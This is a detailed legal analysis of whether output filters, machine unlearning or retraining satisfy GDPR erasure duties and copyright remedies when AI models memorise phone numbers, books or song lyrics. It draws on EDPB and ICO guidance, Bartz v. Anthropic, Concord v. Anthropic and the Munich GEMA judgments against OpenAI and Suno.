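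A filter fits the right to restriction of processing more closely than the right to erasure. Under Article 18, a person can require a controller to restrict the processing of their data, for example while the controller considers an objection. The controller can then store the data but do little else with it. The GDPR's recitals, which guide its interpretation, list "making the selected personal data unavailable to users" as one method of restriction. A filter that blocks a phone number does this. If it also counted as erasure, the right to restriction would have little purpose. This is a strong argument against accepting a filter alone under Article 17, though a filter can still protect the person while the developer deals with the weights.

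### Orders after unlawful training

A supervisory authority can act without an erasure request. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), if a developer had no legal basis for training, the authority has discretion to choose a measure that is appropriate, necessary and proportionate. It can fine the developer, limit the processing for a time, or order the developer to erase the part of the dataset that it processed unlawfully. If erasing only that part is impossible, the authority may order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, depending on the facts and on proportionality. The relevant factors include the risks to people, the gravity of the infringement, the volume of personal data, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible.

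The EDPB mentions retraining as an example of how the developer could remedy the unlawful training, which an authority may take into account before it orders the model deleted. A developer facing such an order could therefore offer to retrain the model, and the authority might then find deletion excessive. Retraining is the milder outcome in this setting, which puts a company that hoped to offer a filter instead in a weak position.

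The developer might still propose machine unlearning, since retraining is only an example. But the EDPB discusses unlearning in a different part of the opinion, among measures that can help a developer justify its processing under legitimate interests. These measures include output filters, a procedure for reporting that a model has memorised someone's data, and "post-training techniques that attempt to remove or suppress personal data". They count in the developer's favour when they go beyond what the law requires. A filter may therefore help make the processing lawful, which would weaken a person's claim to erasure, but that is different from erasing the data.

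An order to delete data can also affect how the model is used afterwards. If the model retains the data and the same company operates it, that company can no longer process the data. If another company operates the model, the authority considers whether that company checked the source of the data and whether a court or authority had already found an infringement. Filters that the second company cannot circumvent can count in its favour.

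If the developer has made the model anonymous, however, the EDPB considers that the GDPR no longer applies to the model's operation and that the unlawful training should not affect the lawfulness of later use. This is the best argument under the GDPR for editing a model after training. The opinion does not prescribe a method of anonymisation, so a weight edit could in principle be enough, as could retraining. The developer might then keep a capability that it gained from data it had no right to use, which the FTC's deletion orders are meant to prevent. But the developer would have to show that the likelihood of obtaining anyone's personal data from the model was insignificant, and the authority could still take measures against the original training.

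National law may be stricter. The EDPB points to an Italian provision under which nobody may use personal data processed in breach of data protection rules. The EDPB's opinion has limited legal force. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, reports that the EU's General Court dismissed Meta's challenge to another EDPB opinion because that opinion had no binding legal effects. Meta's appeal was pending in June 2026. Even so, the EDPB's opinions are a good guide to how national authorities will use their powers, because the EDPB consists largely of the heads of those authorities.

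### Unlearning and sensitive data scraped by accident

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, published in July 2026, addressed unlearning more directly. The relevant passage concerns special categories of data, such as information about health, ethnic origin, political opinions or sexual orientation. The GDPR prohibits processing this data unless a specific exception applies. A developer that scrapes the web on a large scale will collect some of it by accident even after taking precautions, and on a strict reading the whole operation would be unlawful.

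The EDPB offers developers a conditional way out. If the processing resembles a search engine's, if the developer did not intend to collect sensitive data, and if it could not easily have detected the data beforehand, the prohibition applies only within the limits of the developer's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". Within those limits, the developer has duties at every stage:

1. Before collection, it defines precise criteria and excludes websites that typically contain sensitive data.
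2. After collection, it deletes sensitive data from its datasets as soon as it identifies it, including when a person's request plausibly indicates that the data is sensitive.
3. During development, it tests the model's resistance to extraction and installs output filters.
4. After development, it monitors the system's answers. If sensitive data appears, it must act immediately, for example by strengthening the filters or restricting certain prompts.

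The draft says to consider unlearning in the longer term, only after these immediate steps, but its wording is garbled ("should also be considered is necessary"). The EDPB presumably meant "if necessary", but a final version should make clear whether developers have to use unlearning or only consider it. The draft's next sentence allows unlearning as an alternative to output filters or retraining if technological progress enables it to "guarantee deletion" of specific data.

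The condition implies that the EDPB does not believe current methods can do this, which is consistent with the experiments in which edited models still held the information. Elsewhere in the draft, the EDPB says that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model, and it counts this among the harms to weigh before scraping begins. A developer that cites the difficulty of removing data after training therefore also gives a reason why it should have collected less.

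Exact unlearning, in which the developer retrains the affected part of a system, should meet the strict standard of a "guarantee". A method with a proven (ε, δ) bound guarantees only that its results closely resemble those of retraining, but if ε and δ are small enough, this should satisfy anyone who accepts retraining. Gradient ascent and similar edits have no proof, so even excellent test results would not be a guarantee.

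The passage's acceptance of filters for sensitive data, such as a medical history, does not establish that a filter is enough when someone asks for their phone number to be erased. The passage interprets the prohibition on sensitive data, not the right to erasure, and it is lenient only because the developer did not intend to collect the data and could hardly have known that they had it. A developer does know about the phone number once the person has pointed out the number and the prompt that produces it. Even for sensitive data, the acceptance of filters is provisional, because the EDPB expects developers to replace measures that no longer reflect the state of the art.

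The EDPB adopted the guidelines for public consultation on 7 July. They were still a draft on 14 October, when Jameson's *Mind the gap* compared them with the ICO's expectations and described sensitive data as a known problem without a solution.

### Deleting, excluding and filtering

In the ICO's 2024 consultation, most of the developers and industry groups that responded argued that retraining a model to erase the influence of one person's data was impractical or technically impossible. They proposed handling erasure in the application around the model, mainly with output filters. One large developer thought that the companies deploying a model should bear most of the responsibility.

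The developers' case is stronger if, besides using a filter, they delete the person's data from the stored datasets at once and exclude it from all later training. The filter then has to work only until a new model replaces the old one. Suppose a developer starts training a new model from scratch once a year, each run takes 100 days, and the new model replaces the old one as soon as it is ready. Someone whose request arrives just after a run has started would wait 465 days for a model without their data, and the average wait would be about 280 days. That is much longer than the GDPR's deadlines, but the old model's use is temporary, and this approach costs little compared with a separate retraining.

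The plan works only if the developer trains the new model from scratch. Developers often produce the next version by training the existing weights further, and that version keeps whatever the weights already contain. The developer also has to recognise the person's data when it scrapes the web again, which requires keeping some record of what to exclude. Finally, the developer must retire the old model, because if business customers can keep using it for years, anyone looking for the number can too.

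Civil society groups rejected the developers' position outright in the ICO's consultation. They argued that a company that cannot uphold people's rights is developing and deploying its models unlawfully, and must retrain them on compliant data. They accepted that new technology may need new ways of meeting requests but opposed untested ones, and they doubted that filters would stop users who try to get around them.

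The groups are right that a company should not be able to reduce its duties by building a product that cannot comply with them. Article 25 requires controllers to build data protection into their systems from the start. But this does not mean that every justified request requires a full retraining, which would make large models trained on personal data practically impossible to operate. The groups might accept that consequence, but there is little sign that the authorities do.

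The ICO agreed with parts of both arguments. It found that filters may not be sufficient because "they do not actually remove the data from the model". It requires companies to have a way of handling requests about the training data and, if the model contains personal data, about the model too. It warned that a company's processing may be unlawful if it lacks effective tools for this. But it noted that the industry had supplied no clear and verifiable evidence of measures that would work, and that responses about machine unlearning mostly discussed theory.

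Two years later the problem was still unresolved. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ICO began a supervision programme for 11 developers in 2025. In October 2026 it announced that ten of them, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, had changed their practices or promised to. It had paused its work with the eleventh, xAI, because of a formal investigation into the company's Grok chatbot. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the commitments include stronger mechanisms for people to exercise their rights.

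However, the published examples are mostly about information. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* describes how Anthropic explained its purposes more clearly to people who don't use its products, and how Apple promised to document its training purposes and safety measures. Neither change removes anything from a trained model. The ICO also acknowledged that current training practices present "technical challenges" for compliance with data protection law, and said it was raising the matter with the government. It would have had less reason to do so if it thought filters fully solved the problem of erasure.

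Ireland's regulator, the Data Protection Commission, matters more for the largest companies because many of them have their European headquarters in Ireland, which makes the regulator their lead authority under the GDPR. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) reviews its supervision of AI products from 2021 to 2025. This supervision is voluntary, separate from formal inquiries, and meant to influence products before they launch. The review has sections on transparency, the right to object, data minimisation and children, but none on erasure. Early intervention makes sense because keeping data out of a model is far easier than removing it, but it doesn't help people whose personal data is already in the weights.

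The French regulator, the CNIL, lets a controller refuse to retrain a model because of the cost, while the British regulator, the ICO, doubts that a filter is enough because the data stays in the model. These positions are compatible if a filter falls short of erasure but the law does not always require the developer to do more. In that case, the developer should tell the person that the data is still in the model and explain why.

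### A proposed exception for sensitive data

EU legislators may soon add an exception for disproportionate effort to the GDPR, though only for special categories of data. The exception is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. A new Article 9(2)(k) would permit some processing of special categories of data in AI development, and Article 9(5) would set the conditions. Michael and Kostekoglou (2026) describe the Commission's version, and Barczentewicz describes a compromise text that the Council, which represents the member states, considered in May 2026. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026) lists the Council's changes.

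| | Commission proposal | Council compromise, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data covered | Sensitive data that remains despite precautions | Only "incidental and residual" sensitive data |
| When the data may stay | Removal would be a disproportionate burden | Erasure is impossible or manifestly disproportionate |
| Protection required | Against use in outputs, disclosure and other access by third parties | Against further processing, inference and disclosure |
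| Continuing duties | Less specific | Regular checks and documentation throughout the system's life |

Barczentewicz cites memorisation by a model as a case where erasure might be impossible or manifestly disproportionate. So under either version, a developer could leave a memorised diagnosis in the weights if it protected the information well enough.

The Commission seems to have had an output filter in mind, at least for a model that the developer runs on its own servers. A filter could not prevent "access by third parties" to published weights. The May compromise is harder to apply. A model uses its weights to compute every answer, so on a literal reading the developer would continue to process the diagnosis as long as the model was in service, whatever the filter blocked. The Council can hardly have meant that, because the exception would then be useless for any model in use. But the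 word "inference" suggests that the developer must also stop the model from using the diagnosis to reach other conclusions, and a filter that looks only for the diagnosis would not do this.

ztfr.eu criticises the proposal for leaving "disproportionate effort" and "effective protection" undefined, and for giving little guidance on how to erase data from a trained model. It also notes that a developer would still need an ordinary legal basis, such as legitimate interests. The exception would lift the special prohibition on sensitive data without settling whether the rest of the processing was lawful.

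The proposal can support opposite arguments about current law. If developers need a new exception for disproportionate effort, the GDPR presumably has none now, which strengthens the strict reading of Article 17. Developers could reply that the proposal only spells out what proportionality already requires. If it became law, they would add that it makes no sense to require retraining to remove a phone number when a filter is enough for a diagnosis, which is more sensitive. A court might well agree, although the proposed Article 9(5) sets conditions for an exception to a prohibition and does not amend the right to erasure.

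The Commission had also proposed an unconditional right to object to the processing of personal data for AI on the basis of legitimate interests. People could have objected without arguing over whose interests weigh more. According to Barczentewicz, the May compromise dropped both this right and the article that would have confirmed legitimate interests as a legal basis for AI.

None of this is law yet. The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), superseding the May compromise. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the Council wants to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data and make AI training easier. Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), sees the position as weakening data protection and predicts controversy. The final text depends on negotiations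 with the European Parliament, where the camps still had major disagreements in early October (Stroebele Romero, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, 2026).

### The comparison with search engines

The best precedent for accepting suppression is *Google Spain* (2014), in which the EU Court of Justice held that a person can require a search engine to remove certain links from the results for their name. The page stays online and in the search engine's index, and the search engine may still show it for other searches. This remedy, widely known as the right to be forgotten, hides information from one kind of query and otherwise leaves it in place. A filter that stops a chatbot from answering questions about a person appears to work in much the same way.

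The phrase "responsibilities, powers and capabilities" in the EDPB's draft guidelines comes from a later search-engine case, *GC and Others* (2019). The Court held that the prohibition on processing sensitive data applies to search engines, but only once a person asks the operator to review the results for their name, so the operator does not have to check the whole web in advance. The EDPB considers this reasoning relevant to accidental scraping if the circumstances are similar, but warns against treating it as a general exemption.

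*GC and Others* is mainly about when a search engine operator has to act. In case A the person has already made a request, so the open question is how much the developer must do, and the comparison with search engines helps developers less on that question. A search engine's own contribution to the harm is connecting a person's name to a page. Removing the link from searches for the name ends that contribution, and the operator can do this reliably because it knows the page's address. A chatbot filter has to recognise the phone number in whatever form the model writes it, and if the filter fails, the model can still produce the number.

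The search engine also refers users to information that somebody else has published. The person can ask the publisher to remove it, although the publisher's right to free expression may justify keeping the page online. When a model has memorised a number, the developer holds its own copy, which remains in the weights even if publishers remove the original web pages.

Delisting is a compromise between one person's privacy and the public's interest in finding information. A similar compromise could sometimes suit a chatbot. If someone asks for an old conviction to be erased, the developer might block it from answers to questions about that person but let the model discuss the trial in a history of the crime. The public has no comparable interest in a private phone number. The only reason to leave the number in the weights is the expense of removing it, and the search-engine cases do not establish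 that expense is a sufficient reason.

### Case A

The private person in case A wants the developer to erase their phone number. Under the EDPB's test, the model contains the number. The developer cannot claim that it is unable to identify the person, because they can supply both the prompt and the answer.

The person also has a ground for erasure. Assuming the developer relies on legitimate interests, the request counts as an objection, and calls from strangers are a reason related to the person's own situation. The developer has no compelling need for this particular number, and none of the exceptions in Article 17(3) applies. If the developer had no valid legal basis for scraping the pages, the person could rely on unlawful processing instead.

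The developer should therefore delete the number from the datasets it still holds, block it in the chatbot's answers, and exclude it from future training. It can do this within the month it has to reply. These steps will probably stop most of the calls that the chatbot causes, but they do not complete the erasure, because the number is still in the current model's weights. The ICO's reasoning about filters and the separate right to restriction both support this conclusion.

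A weight edit could satisfy Article 17 if it made the number practically impossible to recover. The developer would need to show that the model is no more likely to produce the real number than other possible numbers, even under rephrased questions and after further training, and check that the edit had not made the real number conspicuously unlikely. If the evidence were convincing, the model would no longer contain the number under the EDPB's test, so there would be nothing left to erase. The standard would be an insignificant likelihood of recovery, which is less strict than the "guarantee" in the draft guidelines, but the usual tests of unlearning cannot show that a model meets it.

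If no edit achieves this, Article 17 read strictly requires retraining, since it has no exception for cost. But a supervisory authority is unlikely to order retraining over one phone number, because the volume of data is tiny, the risk is usually moderate, and the EDPB allows authorities to consider financial feasibility. The authority would most probably accept the filter for now and require a model without the number at the next full training run. The person could also sue the developer directly. A court would apply Article 17 without an authority's discretion over corrective measures, so the developer would rely more heavily on the proportionality argument.

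Different facts could change the outcome. If the number belonged to someone hiding from a violent former partner, a filter that failed once in a thousand attempts would be too dangerous, and the authority might require the developer to withdraw the model until it could show that users could not obtain the number from it. If the developer had unlawfully scraped a directory with millions of private numbers, the infringement would be much larger and more serious, and the authority could realistically order the developer to retrain or delete the model.

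If the developer has published the weights, a corrected version will not change the copies that people have already downloaded. Article 19 requires the developer to tell each recipient about the erasure unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The developer could write to companies that licensed the model but could not reach anonymous downloaders.

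## Copyright injunctions, destruction orders and settlements

The GDPR gives people a right to erasure specifically, whereas copyright law lets a judge choose among several remedies, and many lawsuits end in a settlement whose terms the parties set themselves. Whether a post-hoc edit is enough in a copyright case therefore depends on the wording of the order or agreement. A good filter can satisfy a requirement to stop a chatbot from reciting a song, but not a requirement to stop keeping a copy of the song if that copy is in the weights.

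### Injunctions and destruction orders in the United States

Section 502 of the US copyright statute allows a court to grant an injunction "on such terms as it may deem reasonable" to prevent infringement. The copyright owner has no automatic right to one. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the Supreme Court required judges to weigh four factors, which Munich Regional Court I (2026) set out when it applied US law to Suno, a company that generates music with AI:

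1. The owner has suffered irreparable harm.
2. Other remedies, such as damages, cannot make up for it.
3. The balance of hardships between the two sides justifies an injunction.
4. An injunction would not harm the public interest.

A copyright owner who wants an injunction before trial must also show that it will probably win. The injunction must describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, which is difficult if the owner has a large and changing catalogue.

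These factors give a developer good arguments against an order to retrain. Retraining a large model is expensive, the song is a tiny part of the training data, and millions of people may use the model for other things. The same arguments are weak against an order to stop reciting the song, because the developer can usually comply with a filter at low cost.

Under section 503(b), a court may order, as part of a final judgment, the "destruction or other reasonable disposition" of copies made or used in violation of the owner's rights. The order may also cover plates, moulds, masters, film negatives and other articles that can be used to reproduce such copies. A model could qualify either as an infringing copy or as an article used to reproduce one.

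The part about copies applies if the weights are a copy. The statute defines copies as material objects that hold a work in fixed form and from which someone can perceive it, directly or "with the aid of a machine or device". Strictly, the object would be the disk that stores the weights. The definition seems to fit a model that can recite a whole song from memory, but it does not fit one that retained nothing recognisable of the work.

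The part of section 503(b) about articles does not require the weights to be a copy. A model that recites lyrics resembles a printing plate, because the user does not have to supply the text. But unlike a plate, a chatbot has many other uses. In that respect it resembles a photocopier, and a judge would be unlikely to order a library to destroy its photocopier because someone had copied a novel on it. These comparisons alone do not settle whether section 503(b) applies to a large model.

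The words "other reasonable disposition" may matter more, because they allow a judge to order something less than destruction. A court could tell the developer to withdraw a model until retraining or a weight edit had removed the work. This is probably the best basis in US copyright law for using machine unlearning as a remedy. Some plaintiffs want much more, including The New York Times, which asked in its 2023 complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft for the destruction of all GPT models and training sets that incorporate its articles.

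### How fair use limits destruction

Fair use is not infringement, so section 503(b) does not apply to a copy whose making and use were both fair. A court has to examine each copy separately, because a developer may make copies when it acquires a book, during training, perhaps in the weights, and in the model's output.

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by three authors against the developer of the Claude models. He held that training on their books was fair use, but that downloading pirated books to keep in a permanent library was not. He assumed, as the authors contended, that the finished models retained compressed copies of the books, but this did not change his conclusion about training. The authors had not alleged that infringing text reached users, and Anthropic had placed filtering software between the model and the public.

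A filter can therefore help a developer before any court considers remedies, because it supports the argument that the copy left in the weights is lawful. This protection depends on the filter working. The judge added that if users had seen infringing outputs, "Authors would have a different case".

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also had little evidence of copying in outputs. According to Munich Regional Court I, the plaintiffs' expert got Meta's model to reproduce small excerpts in 60 per cent of cases, but testified that it could not produce "any significant percentage" of the books. Other authors could bring stronger evidence, since Llama 3.1 70B memorised far more of some books than of Richard Kadrey's.

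A finding that training was fair use may not permanently protect a model from a destruction order. Section 503(b) covers copies made or used in violation of the owner's rights, so a developer that trained a model lawfully could still expose it to such an order by using it to supply people with copyrighted lyrics. In that case, though, a judge would have good reason to prohibit the infringing use rather than order the model destroyed.

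### The settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic*

After the June 2025 ruling, the authors' remaining claims concerned piracy. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from two pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. Judge Alsup allowed the authors to sue on behalf of other copyright owners, and the final list contained 482,460 books. US law sets damages at no less than $750 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Anthropic could therefore in theory have owed between $362 million and $72 billion. In August 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion.

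Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California gave final approval to the class action settlement on 20 July 2026. The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 per book, before fees and costs. By April, owners had claimed payment for 91.3 per cent of the books.

Anthropic must also destroy the pirated libraries. According to Wolters Kluwer, it must do so within 30 days after final judgment and certify the destruction in writing to the authors' lawyers. The Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, says the duty covers the original files and any copies that originate from them, except those Anthropic is legally required to preserve.

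That exception could preserve some files for years. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that 100 authors and publishers who opted out of the settlement have filed their own lawsuits, in which the files may be evidence. In August 2026, lawyers also appealed over fees, and a class member appealed over the settlement's terms. The settlement takes effect only once any appeals against its approval are resolved.

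The settlement does not require Anthropic to retrain or delete a model. One objector wanted AI models deleted, and others wanted licensing schemes or source attribution in Claude's answers. The US District Court for the Northern District of California overruled these objections because the requests "go beyond the scope of this Settlement". A judge can approve or reject a class settlement but cannot rewrite it, so the decision leaves open whether a court could order a model deleted after a trial.

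The parties could limit removal to the files because the remaining claims were about how Anthropic had obtained and kept the books. The authors had already lost their claim over training, so they were unlikely to win an order against a model. Anthropic also stated that none of its commercially released language models had been trained on any part of the two pirate collections. If so, retraining those models without the pirated files would remove nothing. The expense of retraining is a poor explanation for leaving out the models, because the settlement cost Anthropic about three times Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4.

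Anthropic's statement covers only commercially released models. If it trained an experimental model on the pirated files and that model memorised some of them, the authors could argue that its weights contain copies originating from the files, and Anthropic must destroy such copies. Anthropic could reply that the parties meant ordinary files. The scope of a settlement may therefore depend on whether weights can be a copy, even if the settlement does not address models.

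Destroying the libraries does affect future models, since Anthropic can no longer train on those files. It still has the books it bought and scanned, which Judge Alsup allowed it to use.

### Claims that *Bartz* leaves open

Owners of the listed books gave up their claims about past copying "up to the point of any AI output". They kept claims about past and future outputs, so an owner can still sue if Claude recites a listed novel to a user. They also kept claims about anything Anthropic does on or after 25 August 2025. Owners of unlisted books kept all their claims.

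It is less clear whether an owner can still claim that the weights are an infringing copy. Anthropic would have made any such copy during past training, which the settlement seems to cover. But a company copies the weights again whenever it installs a model on another server, and copying after August 2025 counts as future conduct. An owner who made this argument would still have to overcome a fair use defence.

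The copyright owner of *Harry Potter* could support a claim about outputs by citing the experiment that extracted most of the first book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic could argue that text the model produces only when someone circumvents its safeguards does little harm to the book's sales.

The case against Meta has moved towards piracy too. National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) reports that since March 2026 the authors suing Meta have pursued a claim that it made parts of pirated books available to others while downloading them through the file-sharing system BitTorrent. A remedy for that claim would not naturally involve the model.

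### Guardrails by agreement in *Concord v. Anthropic*

Concord, Universal and other music publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023 over the lyrics of about 500 songs. Before trial, they asked the court to order Anthropic to stop Claude from reciting their lyrics and to stop using the lyrics to train future models.

The publishers and Anthropic reached an agreement on recitation, which Judge Eumi Lee approved in January 2025. Anthropic promised to maintain its existing guardrails and apply them to new models. If the publishers find that the guardrails have failed, they can notify Anthropic, which must investigate and respond, and the judge can resolve any remaining dispute. The agreement is a rare example of a US court approving output controls as the answer to a copyright complaint. But it was an interim arrangement that did not decide whether Anthropic had infringed any copyright, and it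 did not require Anthropic to change its weights.

In March 2025 the judge refused the order on training. The publishers wanted it to cover far more than the 500 songs in their complaint but had not defined a fixed set of works, so Anthropic could not have known exactly what to leave out. They also failed to prove irreparable harm. The judge was not persuaded that training would damage their reputation or their market, and she thought money could compensate for lost licence fees. She also would not assume that a market for training licences deserved protection before any court had decided whether such training was fair use.

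Publishers could avoid the problem of scope by giving the developer a fixed list of songs. The list would define the forget set much better than a reference to a whole catalogue, though it would not show where all the copies are. Proving irreparable harm is harder, especially for publishers that routinely license lyrics for money.

The lawsuit continued after this ruling, and in October 2025 Judge Lee refused to dismiss the publishers' revised claims that Anthropic was liable for infringement by Claude's users. Even if granted in full, the order the publishers had requested would have left existing models unchanged, because its training provision applied only to future models.

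### The Munich order against OpenAI

The Munich court (LG München I) that found German song lyrics in the weights of OpenAI's models went further than the US judges. Its November 2025 judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, prohibits OpenAI from reproducing the lyrics, in whole or in part, in language models. It separately prohibits OpenAI from reproducing them or making them available in a chatbot's answers, even in altered form. Each breach can lead to a fine of up to €250,000 or detention of up to six months. The order does not prescribe a method of compliance and mentions neither filters nor retraining.

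OpenAI asked for six months to comply, but the court granted no grace period. GEMA, the songwriters' society, had sent OpenAI a formal warning in November 2024, a year before the judgment. OpenAI said that training a new model takes six months, so the court reasoned that it could already have trained one.

The court used the same figure when it set the security that GEMA must provide to enforce the order during an appeal. OpenAI wanted a large sum, based on about 18 months of profits it would lose by switching off the models. The court replied that OpenAI could reasonably train a new model within six months to limit its losses, and that it had not substantiated those losses. It set the security at €200,000 for each prohibition. Unlike the judges in California, the court treated retraining as an ordinary way to comply.

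German law also gives the developer fewer arguments that an injunction is disproportionate. The copyright statute expressly allows a defendant to object that destroying or recalling copies would be disproportionate, but it has no such provision for injunctions. The court did not decide whether general principles could still limit an injunction, because it saw no exceptional hardship, given that other companies offered similar technology and OpenAI could take a licence. Because GEMA asked for an injunction rather than destruction, the express proportionality test did not apply, even though removing a copy from the weights can be as burdensome as destroying it.

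An infringer who was not at fault can sometimes pay compensation instead of obeying an injunction, but the court held that OpenAI had been at least negligent. A 2021 study co-written by an OpenAI employee had shown that one of the company's earlier models had memorised training data.

### Whether a filter could satisfy the order

A filter can satisfy the prohibition on outputs for as long as it works, but not the prohibition on copies in language models, because the lyrics remain in the weights. The chatbot's answers were only evidence of that copy.

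The table shows how OpenAI's options would probably fare under the two prohibitions.

| Measure | Copies in the model | Copies in the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Not enough | Enough while it works |
| Moving the weights out of Germany | May end the copying in Germany | No effect |
| Weight edit | Enough if nobody can recover the lyrics | Enough if the lyrics no longer appear |
| Retraining without the lyrics | Enough if the developer found every copy | Enough if the developer found every copy |
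| Licence | Enough | Enough if it covers outputs |

A Conventus Law commentary on the ruling suggests combining filters with licensing or retraining for future versions. This would reduce the risk of further infringing outputs, but OpenAI would still breach the prohibition on copies for as long as it kept the old model on German servers without a licence.

A weight edit would have to be thorough, because German copyright law can protect very short passages. The court found that four lines of the song "Männer", 15 words in total, were protected on their own. The standard extraction test checks for longer passages and could miss one this short. The court also found infringement in answers that mixed correct lines with invented ones. An edit that makes a model garble most of a song but leaves the chorus intact would therefore fail.

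The experiments on unlearning suggest that an edit may only suppress the lyrics, so that a little further training brings them back. Such an edit arguably leaves a copy in place. GEMA needs no new evidence about the current weights of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, because the court has already found copies in them. If OpenAI edits those weights or adopts another model, GEMA will need to show that the lyrics are still there. It might struggle to do so, because it can send prompts to a hosted model but cannot inspect its weights, and an effective filter would block the outputs that would be its best evidence.

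The order might not cover model weights stored outside Germany. A case summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, describes it as forbidding storage on infrastructure in Germany, and OpenAI used servers in several European countries, including Germany. OpenAI could try to comply by moving the weights out of Germany and serving German users from Ireland with a filter in place. GEMA could then sue in Ireland, where the same EU directive protects the right of reproduction, but it would need a new judgment.

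The same summary lists OpenAI's appeal as pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich. The models may change before the appeal is decided. OpenAI had already withdrawn GPT-4 from its chatbot in Germany in April 2025, before the judgment. The court held that this was not enough, because only an unconditional promise to stop, backed by a penalty, removes the legal presumption that an infringer will infringe again.

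### A German court applies US law to Suno

On 31 July 2026, the same Munich court ruled for GEMA against Suno over five well-known songs and the chorus of a sixth, "Mambo No. 5". GEMA's testers had entered the songs' lyrics, titles and musical styles, and Suno's generator had returned recognisable versions of the melodies. The testers made between 4 and 176 identical attempts per song to get the outputs GEMA submitted.

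The order again covers copies in the model's parameters in Germany and copies in the outputs. It also forbids Suno to communicate the songs to the public in Germany by offering such a model or an application that uses one, so Suno cannot comply just by moving the weights abroad. A reliable filter might satisfy this part of the order, because the songs would no longer reach the public, but the order separately prohibits copies in the model. Suno told the court that it no longer kept any weights on German servers, but the court disregarded this statement because it came after the deadline for new facts. The court added that the statement was no substitute for a promise backed by a penalty.

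In the most unusual part of the judgment, Munich Regional Court I held that US law governed the copies Suno had made in the United States for training. It rejected Suno's fair use defence and applied the *eBay* test for injunctions. It found the harm irreparable because Suno could not undo past uses and GEMA could not know how many infringing songs the generator had produced. Damages would compensate only for the past. Suno could avoid the burden of an injunction by taking a licence, which GEMA was willing to grant, and the public would still have other music generators. The court forbade Suno to copy the six works in the United States to train music models.

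Judge Lee had reached the opposite result on training in *Concord*, but on a different request. GEMA named six works and had infringing outputs from all of them, and the Munich court decided the case after full argument. Suno had also bypassed YouTube's download protection to obtain the recordings, which weighed against it. US courts are free to disagree with a German court's reading of US law, and an American judge might still have refused the injunction. GEMA's willingness to sell a licence suggests that money could repair much of the harm, an objection the Munich court dealt with rather briefly.

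Suno also argued that it had introduced safeguards, which made its case like those of Anthropic and Meta. The court answered that this case involved infringing outputs, whereas the American authors had shown none. GEMA contended that Suno had introduced the safeguards only after the lawsuit began and that they did nothing about memorisation. A developer that installs a filter before anyone obtains infringing text or music has a much stronger fair use claim than one that installs it in response to a lawsuit.

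### Music settlements that replace the model

The major record companies sued Suno and its competitor Udio in the United States in 2024 for training on their recordings. In October 2025 Universal Music settled with Udio, and the two companies announced a service trained on licensed music, to launch in 2026. Until the service launched, Udio would keep its existing product running with added filtering and audio fingerprinting, a technique for recognising recordings, and users could not move their songs off the platform.

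Warner Music settled with both companies in November 2025. Suno announced that it would introduce licensed models in 2026 and then retire its existing ones. Retiring a model takes it out of service but does not necessarily destroy its weights. A company could keep the old weights for research, or use the old model's outputs to help train the new one. An agreement meant to remove the influence of unlicensed recordings would have to forbid both.

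These settlements suggest that a developer may agree to replace a whole model if it receives something in return. Udio and Suno obtained licences for valuable catalogues and could time the change to coincide with a new product. Music models are also probably much cheaper to train than the largest language models. But replacement takes time. In the July 2026 judgment, the Munich court noted that Suno had not deactivated the two model versions at issue, v3.5 and v4. GEMA's claim was separate from Warner's, so this does not show that Suno broke its agreement with Warner.

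### Case B

In case B, where a chatbot recites a song's lyrics without a licence, the copyright owner would have a strong claim over the outputs under US law. A fair use defence would probably fail, because supplying complete lyrics to anyone who asks serves much the same purpose as a licensed lyrics website. The owner could recover up to $150,000 in damages for a single song if it registered the copyright in time and the infringement was wilful. The court would probably order the developer to stop the chatbot from reciting the song, and the developer could comply by using a filter. The arrangement in *Concord* is a sensible model for such an order because it includes a way to report failures.

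The owner would have a much weaker case for retraining or destroying the model. A judge could find that the weights contain a copy, but might also find that making it was fair use. Even if the copy were infringing, one song would rarely justify destroying a model with many lawful uses. If the developer took the lyrics from a pirate collection, the judge could order it to destroy those files, as Anthropic agreed to do with its own pirated files.

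The US outcome could change if the filter kept failing after the developer had several chances to fix it, or if thousands of songs were affected. It could also change if the developer had published the weights, because others could then run the model without the filter. In that case, the judge could forbid further distribution until the developer had removed the song from the weights, and a good weight edit would be most useful here. The injunction would not apply to people who had already downloaded the model unless the copyright owner sued them too.

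Under German law as the Munich court applies it, the developer must stop the chatbot from reciting the song and stop keeping the lyrics in the model. It should install a filter immediately, but this would satisfy only the first duty. To satisfy the second, it needs a licence, a model without the lyrics or an edit that makes them practically impossible to recover. It should not count on a grace period, especially if it has already received a warning. The appeal in OpenAI's case could change this if the higher court decides that memorised lyrics are not a copy or that a developer deserves more time.

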